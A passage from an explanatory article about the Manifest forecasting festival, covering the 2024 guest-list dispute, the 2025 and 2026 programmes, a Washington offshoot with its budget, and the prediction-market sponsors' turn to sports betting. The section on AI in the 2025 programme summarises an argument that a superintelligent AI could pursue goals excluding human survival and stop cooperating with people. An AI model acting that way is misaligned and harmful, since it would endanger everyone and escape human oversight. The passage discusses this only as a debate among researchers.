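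A black attendee called Isa almost stayed away for the same reason. At the festival, Isa walked past someone asking Hanania why black people "perform so poorly in so many domains", which Isa said "did not feel great". But Isa found many of the edgy people very nice, and their presence did not spoil the weekend. Isa thought that many reasonable people, including other black people, would tolerate less, and asked the forum not to treat their reaction as a lack of curiosity. Isa later commented that they were unsure what should follow from this and were not asking the organisers to change anything.

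Weinberg told Wildeford that he had conflated the fun at Manifest with offending people. She said the fun was the dancing, the wrestling and the marshmallows, and nobody on the team thought it came from causing offence. The organisers could hold a dull conference in a hotel and still invite Hanania, she pointed out, or invite only kind people to sing around the fire. That answers the charge that the organisers enjoyed the provocation, but it also means they could drop the provocative guests without losing what people loved about the festival.

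Tracing Woodgrains, a writer and featured guest, defended Hanania on the merits, noting that he had publicly argued for prediction markets and told a mostly right-wing audience things it did not want to hear, including the case against factory farming. Woodgrains thought Manifest would benefit from Wildeford's presence, but would rather Wildeford stayed home than used his reputation to keep Hanania out. He agreed with Isa that there was nothing shameful in avoiding such a place, and suggested that different events should have different rules.

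### Does disagreement need a guest list?

Chen's argument about markets is a good reason to want many kinds of trader. If nearly all the traders on a site lean left and underrate Republican candidates, someone who leans right can profit by correcting the price. But two people can trade whenever they assign different probabilities to an event, whatever they believe about race, and they don't have to attend a festival to do it.

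Lukas Finnveden noticed that Chen's list of 57 "speakers" included people who had not spoken. Chen conceded that "special guests" would have been more accurate, and named nine who gave no talk, including Hanania. Special guests received a distinctive badge, an invitation to a dinner, and usually a free ticket. Finnveden argued that Hanania would have been just as free to express his ideas if the organisers had let him buy a ticket like anyone else. I find no good answer to this in Chen's defence. Anyone with a ticket could put a session on the schedule, so removing a name from the website would not have stopped that person from speaking.

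The case for Chau is stronger, because a debate needs an opponent and Chen had invited him to be one.

Bentham's Bulldog defended the guests more broadly. He argued that anyone who thinks hard about ethics ends up with some conclusion that sounds terrible, so a festival that excludes people for offensive views will be left with conformists. Hjalmar Wijk replied that some offensive views reveal more about a person than others. In his view, if someone cornered in an argument about population ethics admits that their theory favours destroying the world, that is weak evidence of what they will do. Someone who keeps writing racist things despite years of criticism reveals more about their values and how they are likely to treat people.

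One commenter on the pseudonymous attendee's post argued that the trouble was beliefs that are about other people in the discussion and threaten their place in it, rather than controversy in general, since nobody would mind a speaker with unusual views on quantum mechanics. Another objected that any belief will put somebody off, and that an anti-nuclear activist might refuse to share a conference with a supporter of nuclear power. But the activist can attend and argue about reactors, whereas Isa had to overhear a discussion of what was wrong with black people. That is a different kind of burden, though the difference does not settle whom the organisers should invite.

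The 9.0 average comes from attendees who filled in the form, so it excludes the unknown number of people who stayed away, such as Wildeford and the speaker who withdrew in 2023. Removing the disputed guests would have deprived Woodgrains and others of meetings they valued. But professional forecasters are central to a forecasting festival's subject, and the organisers could have reduced the risk of losing one by featuring fewer provocative guests while still selling tickets to everyone.

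### How much of this was effective altruism?

Chen guessed that 15 to 25% of attendees identified as EAs, which would be 75 to 150 people. All three organisers were EAs and had taken a pledge to give away part of their income. But the festival's money came from tickets and companies, not EA funders, and Chen did not market it as an EA event.

EAs still argued about it at great length on their own forum. The pseudonymous attendee wanted more distance between EA and the rationalists, because outsiders would blame EA for whatever happened at events like these. One commenter thought the arguing itself was the problem, and guessed that less than a tenth as many EAs would have heard about Hanania's attendance without it.

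Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had been at LessOnline but not Manifest, opposed any attempt to police the guest list. He argued that people who always respect taboos are seldom original, and that taboos tend to spread to related subjects. He expected struggles for power over AI to become too complicated for EAs to win by seeking influence, and thought they would do better to focus on finding the truth. Wei Dai compared this to a country that loses a war and moves its defence budget to the universities, arguing that nobody will listen to what a community has learned about AI if its tolerance for unpopular ideas leads everyone else to shun it. Ngo replied that communities achieve most by doing what their members are already unusually good at. Wildeford's decision to stay away fits poorly with that view, because he was good at forecasting and worked on AI.

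## The 2025 and 2026 editions and the Washington offshoot

David Chee, who had helped with the first festival, was head organiser of the third, held from 6 to 8 June 2025. A colleague whom the website lists only as Rachel was lead organiser, and Austin Chen became an adviser. Before joining Manifold, Chee was a professional gamer who once ranked first in the world at Hearthstone, a digital card game. In Star Spangled Gamblers' *Growing Prediction Markets* (2025), a podcast episode released two days before the festival, he and the lobbyist Pratik Chougule discussed what prediction markets could learn from gaming about attracting users.

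Polymarket was the headline sponsor. Kalshi shared the next tier with Substack, which hosts several guests' newsletters. The smaller sponsors included Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, and Futuur, another prediction market.

Besides the 16 notable guests with markets on their attendance, the organisers listed 35 people under the heading "Plus good odds on". At least four of the 51 worked at leading AI companies: Noam Brown, Aidan McLaughlin and the pseudonymous Roon at OpenAI, and Sholto Douglas at Anthropic. Nate Soares, Joe Carlsmith and Rob Miles, who work on AI safety, returned, and this time Soares had a session.

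### Markets on the 2025 programme

On the Friday, Robin Hanson asked whether futarchy could fix culture. Under futarchy, which Hanson devised, voters choose a goal and then adopt whichever policy market traders expect to serve it best. Suppose a city wants higher household incomes and is considering a railway. An exchange opens two markets in average income ten years from now. Trades in one count only if the city builds the railway, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't. The exchange refunds everyone in the market whose condition isn't met. If the market prices imply an average income of $62,000 with the railway and $60,000 without it, the city builds the railway.

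Hanson had raised his worry about culture the year before. Economist Writing Every Day reports that he said people must either turn the ship of world culture or get off in lifeboats. He has argued elsewhere that harmful customs used to die out with the societies that held them, and that a single world culture is not subject to this selection. A market could in principle replace that selection by paying people who foresee the harm.

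Conditional prices can mislead, though. If traders expect the city to build the railway only when its economy is already booming, they will price income higher with the railway even if the railway adds nothing. Culture also changes slowly, so bets on it may take decades to settle. A trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay only about 14 cents now for a dollar due in 50 years, so few people will bother to correct a wrong price unless the exchange invests the stakes on traders' behalf.

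Noah Sternig recounted Kalshi's internal drama and decisions during the 2024 election. Schwartz (2024), in *Kalshi points to a Trump win*, describes screams in the office two months before the vote, when the chief executive, Tarek Mansour, heard that Kalshi had beaten its regulator in court. The regulator appealed, and the election market did not open permanently until October. Later that month Kalshi's traders favoured Trump, and Mansour called the market more reliable than the polls.

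Trump won, but one result can't settle that comparison. If a market had given him a 60% chance and a polling model 50%, his victory would have been only 1.2 times as likely under the market's forecast as under the model's. A forecaster would need results from many elections, or from many separate contests within one, to tell which was better.

Ric Best of the trading firm Susquehanna spoke about market making, which addresses the thin trading that came up at the first festival. A market maker offers to buy a contract at, say, 49 cents and sell it at 51, so anyone who wants to trade can do so immediately. If buyers and sellers arrive in equal numbers, the market maker earns two cents on each pair. It loses money when the person on the other side knows something it doesn't, so insider trading appeals less to market makers than to Manifold's users.

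Some sessions also addressed doubts about the sponsors' business. Jeremiah Johnson, Isaac Rose-Berman and Christopher Gerlacher held a panel on whether trading and gambling had gone too far in the United States, and an anonymous speaker described life as a professional gambler.

### AI on the 2025 programme

Manifest's *Schedule* previewed 16 sessions and events, four of them on AI, including "Nate Soares and Emmett Shear Fight About AI". Shear co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023. He now runs Softmax, which works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people would want.

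Three months after the festival, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) gives the book's thesis as the claim that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone on Earth will die. The book argues that developers reward an AI for behaving well in training but cannot choose the goals it picks up along the way. Evolution, for example, rewarded people for eating energy-rich food, but they later invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence could likewise pursue a goal that coincided with good behaviour in training but does not include people's survival.

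Shear also distrusts the usual approach, for a different reason. In Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, he and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind debate whether a focus on control and obedience is fundamentally mistaken. They discuss "organic alignment" as an alternative, which treats an AI as something that may have its own values. Researchers could study this approach by simulating groups of AI agents.

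Neither Soares nor Shear expects obedience to be enough, and they disagree about whether anything else would be. Simulated agents that need one another have a reason to cooperate, but a superintelligence would not need people, and by Soares's argument it would stop cooperating with them. For Shear's approach to work, an AI that learned to care about others while it depended on them would have to keep caring after it stopped needing them, as many adults do with their parents. Researchers can test whether this happens in small simulated agents, but a positive result would be weak evidence about a system far more capable than its makers.

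Scott Alexander's talk, "Forecasting Transformative AI Using The Book Of Revelation", was a joke about bad forecasting. He had also co-written a serious forecast, *AI 2027*, published two months earlier. In the written version of the talk, Astral Codex Ten's *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025), he begins by mocking people who thought Napoleon or Saddam Hussein was the Antichrist. Their mistake, he says, was to think their own age uniquely important. But if AI is about to transform the world, he continues, this age really is important, and the prophecy ought to fit the Bay Area's AI companies.

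He then fits the Beast of Revelation to Anthropic. The Beast gives life to an image that speaks, so he says it must be a company with a language model. It has seven heads, and Anthropic has seven co-founders, compared with eleven at OpenAI, five at xAI and three at DeepMind. He takes its ten horns to stand for a "decacorn", investors' slang for a company worth over $10 billion. The number of the Beast is "the number of a man", and the Greek for "of man" is *anthropou*, so he concludes that 666 must be Anthropic's headcount.

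Each head also has a blasphemous name. Alexander finds something blasphemous in the names of all seven founders, including that of Ben Mann, a speaker at the 2024 festival, which he translates as "Son of Man". He calculates that if 1% of people have such names, the probability that all seven founders would is 0.01⁷, or one in a hundred trillion. The arithmetic is right, but the 1% is absurdly low, because someone willing to search several languages and guess at a lost Sumerian root will find blasphemy in nearly any name. If the search works for 90% of names, the probability is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

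An audience member at the festival objected that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Alexander had cast as the Dragon who gives the Beast its power, had no stake in Anthropic. In the written version, Alexander answers that the power might come from Andreessen's lobbying against AI regulation, or that Andreessen might invest later. A theory that can be adjusted like this to fit any fact predicts nothing. The joke also needed listeners who knew both the founders of AI companies and the ways a probability calculation can go wrong, and Alexander could expect to find them at Manifest.

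Noam Brown spoke about reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Because training rewards correct answers, the models learn habits such as checking a step or abandoning a failed approach. Users can get better answers by giving the same model more time. Brown had earlier built programs that beat professionals at poker, and the festival had its own poker tournament.

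On the day of the career fair, Douglas and Ben Cohen of Substack discussed how AI was changing hiring in technology companies.

When the organisers advertised the next festival, they picked eight talks as highlights of 2025. Three were about betting or prediction markets. The two that touched on AI were the one on hiring and a discussion of writing and "slop", low-quality text produced by AI. They left out Soares and Shear's debate, which suggests they didn't see AI risk as the festival's main attraction.

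### The guest list after the dispute

Manifest's 2025 guest list again included Richard Hanania and Stephen Hsu, two of the five guests the Guardian had named in its 2024 article. It also included Cremieux, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about genetics and intelligence. All three were among the 35 additional names, as were Soares and Brown, so the organisers seem to have ranked guests by fame rather than by how much trouble they might cause. The organisers also displayed Cremieux's praise for the festival on its home page. They had evidently kept Chen's policy on invitations after he moved to an advisory role.

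For 2026 the organisers promised "clear community guidelines" and asked readers to suggest "thoughtful, kind humans" to invite. Chen had similarly regretted not inviting more warm and gracious people in 2024. Neither the promise nor the request amounts to a decision to stop featuring provocative writers. Guidelines could help someone like Isa, who overheard an unpleasant conversation, but would do less to address Peter Wildeford's objection to the guests themselves.

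### Sixty-two people in Washington

Ben S., a visitor to the 2025 festival, wanted something like it on the East Coast after little more than a day there. He planned the programme, a friend handled money and logistics, David Glidden coordinated volunteers, and Chougule helped find speakers. Manifest x DC took place on 8 November 2025 in a former rectory that is now a group house, with a party that evening in a former embassy.

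The team looked for parts of Manifest that did not depend on Lighthaven, and thought they could copy the main stage and the habit of turning disagreements into bets. They invited some of Manifold's keenest users and told some Lighthaven regulars about the event early, hoping these people would set the tone. Hanson and Wildeford gave talks, and there were panels on political forecasting and the future of Manifold. Three bloggers who were spending November at Lighthaven joined by video.

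Tickets sold out in six days, more than a month before the event. The 62 people present included organisers, speakers and volunteers, and the team thought they could have filled 90 places without more publicity. They had expected ten cancellations and got five.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tickets, after refunds | $3,217 |
| Sponsorship | $2,000 |
| Total revenue | $5,217 |
| Venues | $1,826 |
| Catering | $1,234 |
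| Supplies, snacks and party drinks | $1,030 |
| Badges, reimbursements and fees | $731 |
| Total costs | $4,821 |
| Surplus | $396 |

If tickets had cost 50% more and sold equally well, they would have brought in about $4,826, just enough to cover the event's costs without sponsors. Eleven of the 16 people who answered the survey said they would have paid that much. The organisers had kept the price low partly because they were nervous about asking friends to buy tickets on faith.

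Those 16 answers are weak evidence that the format worked. Half came from people who had already been to a rationalist unconference, though they made up only a third of attendees. About 38% of that group replied, compared with 20% of newcomers, so the survey is weakest on newcomers, whose reactions mattered most. The organisers offered a refund to anyone who regretted coming and would explain why, and nobody accepted. This is mildly reassuring, although $65 is a small incentive to criticise an event run by acquaintances.

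The early sell-out shows that people wanted to come, but they bought tickets before seeing either house, so the evening is better evidence about the venue. The organisers cleared the rectory at six for a two-hour dinner break, and only about three fifths of the attendees went to the party, which was almost a mile away. At Lighthaven, many people would have walked from dinner to a firepit, and some would have been staying upstairs. The logistics lead thought even a hotel would work for people who had all been to Manifest before, but would be a poor place to teach newcomers the culture.

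Before the event, the team opened a market on what might go wrong. One trader added "Fire!" and bet it up, and others bet it back down. The organisers had not prepared for the worst problem. They had told someone in writing to stay away, then cancelled and refunded the ticket this person bought. The person still came to a brunch the next morning and gradually moved closer to the target of the harassment, who left. The organisers felt they could not remove the person because the restaurant was public, but they admitted that they should have done more and should have had a harassment policy. The main festival in 2024 had people assigned to handle complaints and a list of people to turn away, but the Washington team had copied such precautions less carefully than the festival's playfulness.

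### Plans for 2026

The fourth edition ran from 12 to 14 June 2026. In April the organisers listed what past attendees said they valued most and promised to concentrate on it. The list included good and varied sessions, easier scheduling, structured ways to meet people and keep in touch, and "thoughtful sponsor presence". At that point the organisers were still looking for companies that wanted to recruit at the festival.

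The organisers called Manifest "ostensibly about prediction markets" and said its secret purpose was to bring together friends and people who admired each other online. Chen had described the first festival similarly. But by 2026 prediction markets were a large and contested industry, and a forecasting festival could no longer treat them as a harmless excuse for a gathering.

In *LessOnline 2026*, nomagicpill (2026) writes that a discussion of AI was never more than five feet away at LessOnline, the bloggers' festival held at Lighthaven the weekend before Manifest. Over dinner, staff from leading AI laboratories mingled with cinematographers and the founders of hedge funds and start-ups. The writer found people more apprehensive than excited, and left with a stronger sense of foreboding than after any earlier event. One session persuaded the writer to give $500 to Alex Bores, a congressional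 candidate, to help AI go well. People who stayed for Manifest would have brought these worries with them, but LessOnline draws more heavily on rationalists, and this account doesn't show what people discussed at Manifest.

### Sports betting and the missing sponsors

Kalshi and Polymarket sponsored the festival in 2023 and 2025 but were absent in 2026. WIRED reported their absence on 19 June, and both companies declined to comment. They may have lost interest in a few hundred enthusiasts once they could advertise to sports fans, or the organisers may have wanted different sponsors. Criticism alone probably doesn't explain their absence, since the 2025 programme included a panel on the excesses of gambling while both companies were sponsors.

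The attendees who spoke to WIRED included Dan Schwarz and David Bensoussan, who objected to the companies' reliance on sports betting. Since July 2024, sport had made up roughly 80% of Kalshi's trading volume and 39% of Polymarket's. Kalshi began offering sports markets only in early 2025, so sport's share of its volume since then must have been higher.

Sport had supplied the demand that Hanson kept saying was missing. In Citadel Securities' *Turning Events Into Assets* (2025), Kalshi's founders describe growing from 80 markets in October 2024 to 3,300. During that period they added sport and began selling through stockbrokers such as Robinhood. SBC News (2026) reports that the sportsbooks DraftKings, FanDuel and Fanatics then moved into prediction markets themselves. Hanson had hoped that the first profitable use would be something like hiring, where a company could act on the forecast,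 whereas the price on a football match is of little use to anyone who isn't betting on it.

Kalshi maintains that it is an exchange, not a bookmaker. The two make money differently. A bookmaker might ask customers to risk $110 to win $100 on either team. If one person backs each side, the bookmaker collects $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps $10. But a bookmaker loses money to customers who judge the odds better than it does, so bookmakers often restrict people who win too much. On an exchange, two customers can each pay 50 cents for opposite contracts. The winner gets a dollar, and the exchange earns its fee whoever wins. It has no reason to turn away experts, whose trades should make the price more accurate.

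The distinction also matters legally. At a Brookings (2026) panel in April, the opening speaker said people could bet on sport, a war in the Middle East or local elections, sometimes through gambling companies and sometimes through prediction markets, which use contracts called swaps. The federal derivatives regulator oversees swaps, while the states license gambling. If Kalshi's sports contracts are swaps, the company can argue that it needs no state gambling licence. State regulators have disputed this in a growing number of lawsuits, and by March 2026 federal judges had given conflicting rulings.

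None of this addresses the complaint about what people are betting on. Customers as a group still lose the fees, and a casual fan may be trading against a professional firm. The better defence is that sport could subsidise markets on other subjects. If a company's total volume grew tenfold while the share outside sport fell from 100% to 20%, trading on elections, science and other subjects would still have doubled. Sport also attracts market makers, who could then quote prices on less popular questions. But someone who joins to bet on football has little reason to correct a bad price on AI policy, and the company has little reason to encourage it if most of its money comes from football.
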